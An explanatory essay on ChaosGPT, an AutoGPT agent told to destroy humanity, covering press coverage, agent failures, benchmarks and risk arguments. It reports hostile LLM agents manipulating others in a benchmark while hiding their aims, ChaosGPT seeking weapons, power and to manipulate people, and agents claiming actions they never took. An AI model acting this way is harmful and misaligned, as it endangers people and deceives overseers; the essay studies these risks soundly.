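The attacks succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to take part in harmful behaviour. These rates don't show a sharp decline in safety since ChaosGPT, whose one known attempt to persuade another agent failed, because the two cases are too different to compare. ChaosGPT's request to its helper was about deadly weapons, while many of the actions in the benchmark are much milder and would look normal in another context. The benchmark's hostile agents also had up to 50 turns and instructions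 to hide what they were doing.

The results also bear on the main agent's behaviour, because the hostile agents were themselves language models instructed to manipulate others. The attacks could hardly have succeeded so often if those models had usually refused. This supports the idea that a model will often play a harmful role when told to, at least in a simulation.

Nöther and colleagues also tried putting the malicious instruction in the user's request, or hiding it in material that the agents' tools returned. The systems were vulnerable to both, but a hostile agent inside the group was much more effective. The researchers had good results with a simple defence, in which a language model with no special training for the job checks the messages between agents for signs of manipulation.

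## How was it reported, and did it make the danger look silly?

News sites covered ChaosGPT for about three weeks in April 2023. Their articles used the same footage, so they differ mainly in tone and in how well the writers understood the software.

### From 19 followers to Wikipedia's front page

Vice was among the first to report on the project. Know Your Meme dates the Vice article to 7 April, although the article's own text suggests 6 April. Dexerto, a gaming and internet culture site, published a report on 7 April, and The Decoder also covered the project early.

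Larger outlets followed, with Fox News reporting on ChaosGPT on 10 April and the New York Post on 11 April. By 12 April the story had reached Inquirer Technology, which belongs to a Philippine news group, and Dataconomy, a technology news site. In India, The Quint, Republic World and Outlook Business ran articles. ChaosGPT appeared on Wikipedia's front page on 29 April, nine days after its Twitter account closed.

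Many of these articles repeat one another, so there were fewer original reports than articles. Futurism credited Vice, Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* credited the New York Post, and NTD, an American broadcaster, credited Fox News. Some details changed in the retelling. Fox News had called the bot's commitment to its goal "more than a little unsettling". NTD wrote that the bot's response "unsettled observers, according to Fox News", although Fox News had not quoted any observers.

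ChaosGPT's Twitter account grew from 19 followers in Vice's first article to about 2,600 on 12 April. Other reports put the number at nearly 6,000 (Decrypt), over 7,000 (IFLScience) and about 10,000 (Harrison Dupré). The first video had a much bigger audience, with over 105,000 views by 12 April (Inquirer Technology) and over 119,000 within a week (Know Your Meme). The tweets did modestly, with the one about the Tsar Bomba getting over 160 likes in a week and the one about eliminating humanity getting over 400.

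The account grew while the coverage spread, but these figures don't show that the press made ChaosGPT popular. The growth could have come from people sharing the video, and reporters may have noticed ChaosGPT because it was already popular. Following the account also didn't mean supporting it. Harrison Dupré hoped most followers were "voyeurs" and saw far more derision than praise in the replies.

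The story also appeared when people were already nervous about AI. *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023), from the Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press, described a series of AI scares that spring. A Belgian newspaper had reported that a man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about a real law professor. More than 20,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on further AI development. The article did not mention ChaosGPT, but other outlets reported the agent's few Google searches alongside warnings about disaster. Fox News ended its article with the open letter, and Futurism cited a finding that about a third of experts thought AI could cause a "nuclear-level" catastrophe.

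### Alarm, jokes and plain description

The alarmed articles focused on what ChaosGPT threatened to do. The Quint called the project "a chilling demonstration of the power and potential dangers" of AI. Republic World wrote of "horrifying goals" and "ominous tweets". Outlook Business' *After ChatGPT, What Is ChaosGPT, The AI Threatening To Destroy Humanity?* named Google's Bard and ChatSonic, then presented ChaosGPT as a new product in a crowded chatbot market.

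Fox News ran an alarmed article about ChaosGPT but ended it by telling readers that the bot's plans for world domination "did not extend beyond these few tweets".

Other writers treated ChaosGPT as a joke. The Decoder told readers that if they were still there, "ChaosGPT probably wasn't successful yet". IFLScience opened with a mock announcement: "We regret to inform you that right now, as you read this," an AI program was trying to destroy humanity. Futurism ended with "Better luck next time, kid." Harrison Dupré agreed with the model's output that global dominance was an inefficient goal ("Extremely inconvenient!"). These jokes all depend on the gap between what ChaosGPT was supposed to do and what it did.

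Several of the joking articles also made a serious point. Futurism found the experiment "legitimately worrying", mostly because of the human motives behind it. IFLScience suggested that a bot like this, or a more powerful successor, could influence some people, and gave the example of a Google engineer who had hired a lawyer for the company's chatbot. That argument about manipulation is better than anything in ChaosGPT's own plan, because a program may not need to be very persuasive to influence someone already inclined to believe in it.

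Plain description was less common. Know Your Meme's entry accurately describes "often unsuccessful" attempts by an experimental AI to harm people. Inquirer Technology tried to explain the program's behavior by comparing it to a child told to clean a bedroom, who understands that this means putting the toys away, sweeping the floor and making the bed. In the same way, ChaosGPT could act on "destroy humanity" because it could interpret the words, and it needed no motives of its own. The comparison works for planning, but it makes the program sound too capable, because a child who understands the instruction can usually clean the room too.

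Inquirer Technology also exaggerated how alarmed other outlets were. It wrote that ChaosGPT had "spooked numerous news outlets", which supposedly called the agent "definitive proof" that AI is destructive. It did not name any of them, and Fox News, one of the largest outlets to cover the story, had made no such claim.

### What the press got wrong

The most common mistake was attributing AutoGPT to OpenAI. Fox News called ChaosGPT a modified version of "OpenAI's Auto-GPT". NTD repeated this, and Republic World made the same mistake, citing the New York Post. The confusion is understandable because the names are similar and AutoGPT relied on OpenAI's models. thezvi correctly credited AutoGPT to Toran Bruce Richards that same month.

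*AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity*, from the technology news site BGR, said ChaosGPT could not recruit other AIs because of "protections built into OpenAI's base Auto-GPT programming". But the refusal came from the model behind the helper agent, not from AutoGPT. The mistake matters because readers could easily credit AutoGPT with a safety system that its published instructions don't contain.

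The least reliable article in this group was Dataconomy's *Meet ChaosGPT*, in which Eliaçık (2023) claimed that ChaosGPT could "introduce controlled disruptions to the model's parameters" to make its output more chaotic. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. The known accounts of the project don't describe any change to them.

There may be an innocent explanation, because "parameters" has a second meaning. A user in the ChaosGPT thread on OpenAI's forum mentioned that API customers can set "parameters" such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are. Any customer can change the temperature, and doing so doesn't change the model itself. But Eliaçık presented the supposed disruptions as a "unique feature" of ChaosGPT.

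Eliaçık also wrote that the five goals were "hard-coded" and that the user could not change them, although ChaosGPT's maker had chosen them. According to the same article, ChaosGPT claimed to have "infiltrated various government agencies and corporations" and gained access to sensitive information. The claim does not appear in the tweets and "thoughts" that other outlets quoted. Even if the model did write it, it would have been false, since none of the reported steps involved breaking into anything.

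The examples were just as misleading, because ChaosGPT ran on its maker's computer and the public had no way to ask it for anything. Eliaçık warned that asking it for a poem might send all of someone's money to an offshore account, and that asking for a joke might set off a cyberattack on a nuclear power plant. Eliaçık then advised readers to avoid interacting with ChaosGPT, assured them that "it is just a chatbot", and suggested following it to learn its latest intentions.

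There were smaller errors elsewhere:

| Claim | Correction |
|---|---|
| IFLScience: Auto-GPT is a large language model. | It is a program that sends requests to a language model. |
| Fox News: the bot warned, "Use at your own risk." | AutoGPT's developers wrote this warning about continuous mode. |
| BGR: continuous mode triggered the tweet about destroying humanity. | Continuous mode only removed the need for approval. The maker's goals and the model's plan led to the tweet. |
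| BGR: ChaosGPT eventually gave up. | The maker stopped publishing. Nobody else knows how the run ended. |
| Eliaçık: ChaosGPT threatened to wipe out cities with the Tsar Bomba. | Its tweet asked what would happen if it got hold of one. |

Most of these errors make ChaosGPT sound more independent or more powerful than it was, but BGR's claim about built-in protections makes the software sound safer.

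### How did people react?

A user posted the video on AutoGPT's server on Discord, a chat platform, with the comment "This is not funny." Vice reported that some people in the community were horrified. Its writer disagreed with the Discord user, "for now, at least", citing ChaosGPT's two tweets.

On OpenAI's forum, most people were amused. The first person to reply thought the project sounded like clickbait and predicted that ChaosGPT would only try to convince people that it was good at taking over the world. Another said it reminded them of Professor Chaos, a small boy's supervillain identity in the cartoon *South Park*, and called the Twitter account "pure genius". A third pointed out that ChaosGPT was making classic villain mistakes, such as announcing its plans.

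One user took ChaosGPT seriously enough to want the project shut down at once, because a program that can run its own code might break into a country's nuclear weapons systems. They suspected that the search for the Tsar Bomba was a trick to make ChaosGPT look harmless. Others replied that OpenAI had tested GPT-4's hacking ability and found it weaker than a human professional's, and that ChaosGPT was closer to "a troll bot" than a hacker. The worried user asked what would happen when a later model was better at hacking. They wrote that they hadn't supported the proposed six-month pause in AI development before, but "this changed my mind".

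That user's question about later models was reasonable, but the theory about the Tsar Bomba wrongly treated a sign of weakness as proof of hidden ability. If an AI's failures also count as evidence that it is dangerous, no result could be reassuring.

Reactions on LessWrong were divided too. One commenter was "absolutely floored" to realise that somebody could simply tell a much better agent to destroy the world. They had been imagining complicated disasters in which an AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to win. Another disliked the joke that had formed around the project, in which people tell an AI to hurt them and laugh when it fails, and wanted people to be outraged instead.

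These comments come from a few people who chose to write them, mostly on forums for AI enthusiasts and people worried about AI risk, so they can't show how common each reaction was among the general public.

### The paperclip maximiser

People who complain that ChaosGPT trivialised AI risk argue that a cartoon villain gives the public the wrong idea of what researchers are worried about, and that people who watch it fail will come away reassured.

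Vice raised the first point in its original article by contrasting ChaosGPT with the paperclip maximiser, a well-known thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI would seek more metal, machines and money, because all of these lead to more paperclips. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't make paperclips when it is off. Eventually it might use up everything on Earth, including the people, whose bodies contain small amounts of iron. Human extinction would then be a side effect of a goal that sounded harmless, even though the AI didn't hate anyone.

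ChaosGPT reverses this because its maker put the harm directly into the goal. Its hostility is therefore not evidence of whether an AI with an innocent goal would become dangerous. The same is true of its other goals. In the thought experiment, the AI gathers resources and protects itself because doing so helps it make paperclips. ChaosGPT's maker asked for both in the prompt, but a viewer could easily think that ChaosGPT had confirmed the theory.

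A LessWrong commenter argued that ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than AutoGPT with the goal of making cookies. In the commenter's view, the danger depends on how effectively an agent pursues its goal, since a powerful enough agent could cause a disaster while pursuing almost any goal. Someone else replied that it would be far more striking if an agent with an ordinary goal decided by itself that it had to destroy humanity.

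That person also remembered hearing that someone had given a similar agent the goal of making paperclips, and that the agent reportedly identified the danger and switched to researching how to make AI safe. They could not remember where the story came from. If true, it illustrates how hard such a test would be. Language models learn from text that includes many discussions of the paperclip maximiser, so the word "paperclips" may be enough to prompt the model to write about AI safety. A product less associated with AI safety would make a better test.

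ChaosGPT was a bad illustration of the worry behind the paperclip maximiser, that an AI could cause a disaster while pursuing a harmless goal. But researchers also worried that people would use AI to cause harm on purpose, and those people would be expected to give it a hostile goal. thezvi expected some people to ask an agent for destruction and others to give it a well-meant instruction, such as ending world hunger, stopping climate change or delivering coffee at 8 am "no matter what", which a powerful agent could carry out in a disastrous way. ChaosGPT was an example of deliberate misuse only, so it is a mistake to treat it as an example of AI risk in general.

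### Did its failure reassure people?

Some people found the failure comforting. BGR called it "reassuring" to see bots like ChaosGPT fail, and Futurism called it "refreshing". A LessWrong commenter wrote that AutoGPT had made them less worried about GPT-4 and its larger successors. They had expected ChaosGPT to wander around its objective without getting closer to it, and it did even worse. They took this as some evidence that connecting language models in this way would not produce a truly general AI.

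This person had made a prediction, compared it with what happened and adjusted their view, rather than simply laughing the danger away. They also accepted that AI might become much better at planning, perhaps within five years. It was reasonable to be less worried about AutoGPT as it was in April 2023, but it would have been a mistake to assume that later agents would fail in the same way.

The press mostly avoided that mistake, and several of the articles that made fun of ChaosGPT also included warnings about future AI. After using the word "reassuring", BGR added that a more advanced bot might one day complete such tasks. IFLScience called the attempts "pretty laughable" but added that they could become a concern as AI progressed.

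People can joke about a danger and still worry about it. thezvi was seriously concerned that AI could kill everyone, but he joked about AutoGPT by alluding to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic novel whose guidebook sums up the Earth as "mostly harmless". He wrote that AutoGPT was harmless "for now" and that people should update the entry as soon as it became mostly harmless.

Treating ChaosGPT as a comedy could still make people take later warnings less seriously. thezvi thought it was better for people to build weak agents early, because problems would then appear gradually and people could correct their mistakes. This only works if people treat the early problems as warnings. If they get used to laughing at agents with terrible goals, they may be slower to notice when one becomes competent. One LessWrong commenter expected late-night comedians to mock any politician who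 proposed making such experiments a crime. Another reported that people on Twitter were still answering concerns about AI with the advice to unplug it, which would have worked on ChaosGPT.

### The audience and the train

A LessWrong commenter compared the reaction to AutoGPT with a story from early cinema. In the 1890s, an audience supposedly ran screaming from a Lumière brothers film of an approaching train because they could not tell it from a real one. The commenter said people watching ChaosGPT similarly lacked the experience to tell its talk from real ability.

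The commenter then said the comparison fails because a filmed train can never leave the screen, while AutoGPT was harmless only because it worked so badly, and developers were trying to improve it. The commenter suggested comparing it instead to the mogwai from the film *Gremlins*, a cute pet that becomes dangerous if its owner breaks a few strict rules, and some owner will eventually break them.

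The story of an audience panicking at a film of a train is still a useful comparison for the coverage. The most alarmed articles treated a performance as real, as that audience supposedly did. The opposite mistake is to conclude that real trains are harmless because the one on the screen is. The comparison also fits because film historians doubt that the audience ever panicked, and there is similar doubt about Inquirer Technology's unnamed "spooked" outlets and NTD's unsettled "observers".

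### Did it help people take AI agents seriously?

The main defence of ChaosGPT is that it made an abstract subject easy to understand. Anyone can follow "someone told an AI to destroy humanity, and it started googling weapons", whereas the paperclip maximiser takes a paragraph to explain. One LessWrong commenter expected the demonstration to do "immense good" for public awareness, and said it had affected them emotionally in a way earlier arguments had not. Groups that work on AI risk also found it useful. The Center for AI Safety used it to introduce language agents in its newsletter, and two months later Hendrycks and colleagues included it in their overview of catastrophic risks.

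ChaosGPT may not have been what brought AI agents to wide notice, because AutoGPT was already spreading fast before most of the ChaosGPT articles appeared. A user in the same OpenAI forum thread wrote that their news feed was "blowing up" with stories about AI agents, including ChaosGPT, but thought the reason was that GPT-4 had made agents produce interesting results. ChaosGPT probably reached some people who would never have read about a business automation tool, but it also benefited from the attention AutoGPT was already getting.

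This kind of attention also has a drawback. The forum user who came to support the six-month pause did so partly because they thought ChaosGPT might be hiding its real abilities. Someone persuaded by an exaggerated account can change their mind again when they learn how little the program could do, and may then be harder to convince with better evidence.

Some critics made the opposite complaint that spring, that coverage made AI look too powerful. CJR quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who called the open letter "dripping with #Aihype", and reported that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thought the letter made real harms from AI harder to tackle. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, argued that apocalyptic warnings make OpenAI's technology seem important and therefore valuable. None of these remarks was about ChaosGPT, but they apply easily to articles like Eliaçık's.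 ChaosGPT caused nobody a real problem, unlike the chatbot that produced a false accusation of harassment against a law professor.

This criticism and the charge of trivialisation can both be right. Coverage can exaggerate what a current program can do and, by presenting it as a film villain, make the possible dangers of later programs harder to take seriously. Dataconomy's article came close to doing both when it described an imaginary nuclear meltdown and then reminded readers that this was just a chatbot.

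ChaosGPT made some people laugh and others worry, but no published study appears to measure whether it made the public as a whole take AI risk more or less seriously. An ordinary poll from 2023 could not settle the question, because the open letter, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and news that the US government was considering AI regulation all came within a few weeks of the videos, and any of them could have changed people's views. Researchers would need to show the ChaosGPT video to one randomly chosen group, give another group a different explanation of AI risk, and compare their opinions afterwards, preferably again some months later.

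## Why did it get nowhere?

ChaosGPT could have failed because the model planned badly, because AutoGPT was unreliable at carrying out any plan, or because the program had no access to anything dangerous. All three could be true. Better models and software can fix the first two problems in later agents, but an agent's access depends on what people connect it to and what it can obtain for itself.

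### Plans that ignored the tools

None of the published steps, from the weapons search to the tweets, could have brought ChaosGPT closer to its goal.

ChaosGPT made plans that suited its goal but that it didn't have the tools to carry out. The hostile goal doesn't explain this, because agents with kind goals planned in the same way. BabyAGI, a similar program, came with "Solve World Hunger" as its default objective. When Avram Piltch tried it in April 2023 for Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, its first list of tasks included working with world governments, setting up food banks and campaigning against poverty. Piltch asked how a chatbot running on his PC was supposed to do any of that.

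New Atlas' *The insane promise*, a hands-on review from about a month after AutoGPT's release, called the program's initial plans "often extremely impressive" but found it much worse at carrying them out.

The model was only part of the reason ChaosGPT failed, because there was no good plan for destroying humanity with a search engine, some files and perhaps a Twitter account. Ethics aside, the best response would have been to report that the goal was out of reach. AutoGPT had a command for declaring a task complete but none for declaring it impossible, and in the second video the model moved on to an easier goal.

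### Loops and forgotten work

AutoGPT also failed at jobs that were well within its reach. Will Knight of Wired asked it to find a public figure's email address, and it didn't get the address right. New Atlas gave it four jobs:

- A song finder chose five campfire songs and saved the lyrics and chords. It then started over and spent at least ten more steps wandering around music websites without adding anything, until the reviewer stopped it.
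- A birthday card designer worked for ten minutes and returned the reviewer's own text with three short bullet points.
- A bot that was supposed to find technology stories got stuck almost immediately in repeated Google searches.
- A social media manager took 20 steps to write a bland strategy document, then got stuck in searches too.

The last of these is the closest to ChaosGPT, whose plan for manipulating people also depended on running a social media account.

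Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the "finite context window", which could make AutoGPT "go off the rails". With GPT-3.5, the prompt and reply together could hold only about 3,000 words, so the program had to drop older material as new results came in. The prompt might then contain the goal and the list of commands but no record of an earlier search, so the model was likely to repeat it. The long-term store didn't solve this, because it retrieved passages that resembled the current exchange, and these didn't necessarily show which jobs were finished.

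BabyAGI had a similar problem. When Tom's Hardware asked it for five Windows 11 tutorials, it kept writing the first one on its list, replacing the whole list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier.

thezvi thought loops would be easy to fix. A program can certainly compare each new command with the previous ones and block exact repeats. That wouldn't have stopped the song finder, though, which kept visiting different pages and still got nowhere.

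It is unknown whether ChaosGPT got stuck in loops. The press accounts don't describe any, but the maker had good reason to leave repeated searches out of a video.

### Invented facts and imaginary actions

Piltch's most successful AutoGPT session at Tom's Hardware produced a three-page website for a fictional design company, in about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. He had specified that the company collected no user data, but AutoGPT wrote in the privacy policy that the company might collect "several types of personal information". On the home page, it described a team of experienced developers who did not exist. Piltch admitted that he had given the program few details, but wrote that a human designer would have come back with questions, while AutoGPT could only ask for permission to take its next step.

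The model also reported doing things it had not done, which is a worse problem for an agent. While writing a Windows tutorial, it wrote that it needed to test the text on a group of users. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although there were no users. During the website job, its plan included uploading the pages to a server by FTP, a method of transferring files. As far as Piltch knew, AutoGPT had no command for this, and he had given it no password. It uploaded nothing, but its next "thoughts" included a reminder to focus on "our successes with FTP(S) transfer".

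Such mistakes persisted in the agent loop because the imaginary upload became part of the next prompt. In a chat, a person can correct a false claim before the model builds on it, but continuous mode removed that check. ChaosGPT's unsupported claim that it could already manipulate people may be an example, since its later steps relied on that claim.

### How errors add up

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes can fail at most long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went. The probability of completing the task is then *p*ⁿ. At 95% a step, the agent would complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 50-step task about 8% of the time.

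But if an agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its failed steps, its success rate per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs four out of five failures has an effective rate of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 99%.

| Success at each step | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, no repairs | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95%, no repairs | 36% | 8% |
| 95%, half of failures repaired | 60% | 28% |
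| 95%, four in five failures repaired | 82% | 61% |

An agent that is good at noticing what went wrong therefore doesn't need to be nearly perfect at every step. AutoGPT was bad at this. Its "criticism" field gave the model no new information to check its work against, and the imaginary user feedback shows that such a check can be of little use. An error message from a crashed program is more useful because it comes from outside the model.

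Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly. AutoGPT's errors were not independent, because a false statement in the prompt made later mistakes more likely. But many steps in a typical plan are unnecessary, so an agent can get them wrong and still finish.

The calculation helps explain why AutoGPT seldom completed long jobs, but it does little to explain why ChaosGPT failed. Most of the steps in the videos worked, and the only clear failure was the helper's refusal. Even if every step had worked, ChaosGPT would have been no closer to its goal.

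### What did a run cost?

Every step also cost money, because OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A step with 4,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would have cost $0.15 ($0.12 for input and $0.03 for output), or $7.50 for 50 steps. Much of the input was text that the program sent again at every step. New Atlas estimated $14.40 for 50 steps, based on 8,000 tokens a step.

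At 15 cents a step and one step a minute, roughly the pace of the website job, a full day would have cost $216. If ChaosGPT ran without a break from the first video on 5 April to the tweets of 9 April, as Harrison Dupré's account suggests, the bill would have been about $860. That is a lot to spend on a joke, which is a small reason to think that the maker stopped and restarted it.

The bill would have been much smaller with GPT-3.5. The song finder at New Atlas made 94 requests for about 45 cents, or half a cent each. At GPT-4's prices, half a cent would buy about 160 tokens of input, fewer than AutoGPT's standing instructions use, so most of those requests probably went to a cheaper model. Cost may have limited how long the maker left ChaosGPT running, but more steps of the same kind wouldn't have helped it.

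### How well did agents do in tests?

Researchers were soon testing agents on tasks that people can complete. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for AI assistants, each with one short correct answer. (One of the six authors worked at AutoGPT.) An easy question asks how many participants a US government health website lists for a particular clinical trial on acne patients. The hardest questions can require many steps and several tools. Two more people independently answered each question to check that it was clear. People typically took 6 to 17 minutes per question, depending on difficulty.

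Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a shop's web pages. They wrote 812 tasks, such as posting a question about whether one needs a car in New York. For a task like this, a program checks whether the post appeared in the right forum with the right content. For comparison, five computer science students attempted 170 of the tasks and took just under two minutes per task on average.

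| Test | People | Agents in 2023 | Later agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 92% | AutoGPT with GPT-4: 5%; GPT-4 with plugins: 15% | Claude Opus 4 (2025): 65% |
| WebArena | 78% | GPT-3.5: 9%; GPT-4: 14% | ScribeAgent (2024): 53% |

AutoGPT's GAIA score comes from *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), a paper about a rival agent, which used the 300 questions whose answers are not public. AutoGPT's score of 5% means it answered 15 correctly, three more than GPT-4 did without AutoGPT's searching and planning. Mialon and colleagues called AutoGPT's results disappointing compared with plain GPT-4, even on the easiest questions, where *MMAC-Copilot* reports a higher score for AutoGPT. They suspected that its prompt or settings were partly responsible for the results, and they also found it slow.

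GPT-4 did about three times as well as AutoGPT when a person chose its plugins, which are add-ons for tasks such as browsing and calculation. It sometimes went back a step or reworded a search that hadn't worked. This suggests that AutoGPT was limiting GPT-4's performance, although the comparison is not entirely fair, because a person did part of the job by choosing the tools.

The failures in WebArena resemble those in the reviews. GPT-3.5 invented answers, repeated invalid actions and ran out of steps. But GPT-4, when told to stop if a task was impossible, wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Without that instruction, its score rose from 11.7% to 14.4%. ChaosGPT made the opposite mistake and never gave up on an impossible goal, so a few words in the prompt may determine which error an agent makes.

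GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues made several versions of many tasks, and GPT-4 completed every version in only four of 61 such sets. For instance, copying one code project could be easy, while copying all of Facebook's projects required repeating the same action many times. The researchers suspected that the models could not explore or recover from failure.

In 2023, ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, ran a more direct test of what ChaosGPT was supposed to do. It gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

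These results are now out of date. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 newer models on 165 of the GAIA questions, and Claude Opus 4 got 64.8% right. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% with one agent program and 49.7% with another, so changing the software around the model made almost no difference in this comparison. Both scores were far above anything GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

Reports of WebArena scores conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the best agents at 35% to 45%, but *WebOperator* (2025) had already listed ScribeAgent at 53%. Nobody should expect 100%, because many of the tasks cannot be done, according to *WebATLAS* (2025), which instead uses a cleaned-up set of 165. It cites the students' 78% as evidence, but this is weak support because about half of the students' failures came from misreading a task or leaving it unfinished. The later scores in the table are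 for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are best read as a minimum for the agents of late 2026.

### What would a better model have changed?

Even a skilled and patient person with the same commands and Twitter account could not have destroyed humanity in April 2023. Unlike the model, this person would have remembered earlier searches and would not have imagined uploads or told the public about a secret plan to manipulate it. But they would still have had only 19 followers and no weapons, laboratory, staff or money.

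ChaosGPT would have failed even with excellent planning and a reliable loop, because it had no way to get nuclear weapons. A better model might have written persuasive tweets and realised this sooner.

However, a competent agent can gain more access. It could earn money, persuade people to act for it, or find security flaws in other people's computers. AutoGPT could already run code and use the internet, which was harmless mainly because the model did so little with these tools. The skilled person in the example couldn't end the world with them but could commit fraud or break into a poorly protected company. ChaosGPT's model was broadly right when it wrote that it needed more power first, but it was very bad at getting any.

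thezvi suggested money as a test of this. An agent that could earn more than it cost to run, without a low limit on its income, could use the profit to do more of the same and gather resources and power. At 15 cents a step, AutoGPT was nowhere near this. thezvi could find only a few claims of usefulness, mostly for market research.

People can also give an agent access directly. By the end of April 2023, Joshua Browder, head of the consumer service DoNotPay, said he had connected AutoGPT to his bank, credit report and email and told it to save him money. He reported a gain of $217.85, partly from cancelled subscriptions. New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's own software had done most of the work and noted that the story was good marketing. Reviewers couldn't trust AutoGPT with a list of songs, but if Browder's account is true, it had access to his bank account within a month of its release.

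### How much can one failed run show?

ChaosGPT's failure to destroy humanity is almost no evidence about how capable it was, let alone how capable agents are in general. Every agent of 2023 would have failed, and so would a skilled person with the same tools. ChaosGPT's smaller failures, such as the unpersuasive tweets, are better evidence, because a more capable agent could have avoided them. They also match what reviewers and researchers found when they gave AutoGPT ordinary jobs.

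One LessWrong commenter was wary of treating AutoGPT's failure as evidence against the whole approach of connecting language models in this way, because AutoGPT's design seemed obviously flawed. The commenter had spent a long time trying to get ChatGPT to run games of *Dungeons & Dragons* and had found that some ways of arranging the prompts worked far better than others.

The GAIA scores support this caution. AutoGPT answered 5% of the questions and some agents in 2025 answered about 65%, but all of them were language models that used tools over many steps.

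## Did it show a real danger?

People who work on AI risk began citing ChaosGPT within weeks. They worried that once agents can do serious harm, somebody will give one the same goal. They didn't claim that ChaosGPT itself could have killed anyone.

### How safety researchers used the case

The Center for AI Safety argued in its April 2023 newsletter that ChaosGPT was not intelligent enough to use dangerous weapons and had no way of getting any, so the most it could do was tweet. But it added that if AIs that can cause severe harm are ever built, only one person would need to ask for that harm. It also saw agents like AutoGPT as a step towards dangerous systems, because people check fewer of their actions.

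Hendrycks and colleagues discussed ChaosGPT in their chapter on malicious use. They called it "merely a warning" because it could not make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or "survive and spread". Those abilities would make a successor dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a later paper about very advanced AI, calls demonstrations like ChaosGPT "impotent" but says they hint at what a better agent might attempt on similar instructions.

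The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote two essays on the subject, and only the second mentions ChaosGPT. In the first, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he cites AutoGPT as proof that people can turn a language model into a system that pursues goals. He argues that once a recipe for a dangerous AI is widely available, "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough, but he gives no example of anyone trying.

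In the follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio considers why anyone in their right mind would ask a computer to destroy humanity. He replies that history is full of people doing terrible things, and that ChaosGPT illustrated "(as a joke for now)" how easily someone could give the instruction. He adds that AI was not yet competent enough to carry it out, "but what about 5 or 10 years from now?"

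The LessWrong commenter who was "absolutely floored" by ChaosGPT began to ask whether anyone on the planet could use AI to destroy the world if they seriously tried. Another commenter thought researchers had long expected people to build agents from language models, but guessed that some of them had not considered that someone might actually run ChaosGPT.

None of these writers examined the run in any detail, so their agreement adds no evidence about what ChaosGPT did. They used the run to illustrate an argument, which has to be judged on other grounds.

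### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone builds an agent that is capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. Many people can use it, because the software is public or access is cheap.
3. At least one of them gives it a destructive goal.
4. The agent goes along with the goal.
5. Nobody stops it in time, and one success does damage that people can't undo.

ChaosGPT is good evidence that somebody will give an agent a destructive goal, since the first video appeared only six days after AutoGPT became public. It is also some evidence that a model may go along with such a goal. The run is not evidence on the much more disputed questions of whether anyone will build an agent capable of catastrophe and whether other people could stop it.

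### How likely is at least one attempt?

Suppose each user has the same small probability *p* of giving an agent a destructive goal, regardless of what the others do. The chance that a particular user doesn't do it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* users does it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one user in a million would try, the results are:

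| Number of users | Average number of attempts | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.9% |

Even very rare behaviour becomes almost certain when a product has enough users. The figure of one in a million is invented, and ChaosGPT suggests that it is too low for people who would jokingly tell an AI agent to destroy humanity. Somebody did so within a week of AutoGPT's release, when it almost certainly had far fewer than a million users.

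The figure for serious attempts could be much lower. Someone who wants to make a funny video has little reason to use an agent that might succeed. But people can misjudge an agent's abilities, and a capable agent might carry out a joke instruction as faithfully as a serious one.

The danger also depends on how often attempts succeed. If each of *n* users makes an attempt with probability *p*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. Suppose one user in a million tries and one attempt in a thousand works. The chance of a success is then about 0.1% with a million users and about 10% with 100 million. For ChaosGPT, *s* was practically zero, so a million more people running the same program would have made no difference.

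Bengio proposes a fuller calculation, which also allows for accidents and for society's defences. He asks readers to estimate the probability of four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a medium-sized company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
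- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He assumes no relevant change in society or regulation. The overall risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens.

With made-up estimates of 50% for A, 90% for B, 50% for C and 80% for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2, or 9.5%. If ChaosGPT convinces someone with these estimates that B is certain, their risk estimate rises only to 10%, because they already thought B was likely. If they instead become more confident in society's defences and raise D from 80% to 98%, it falls to about 1%. ChaosGPT should therefore barely change the risk estimate of anyone who already expected malicious users.

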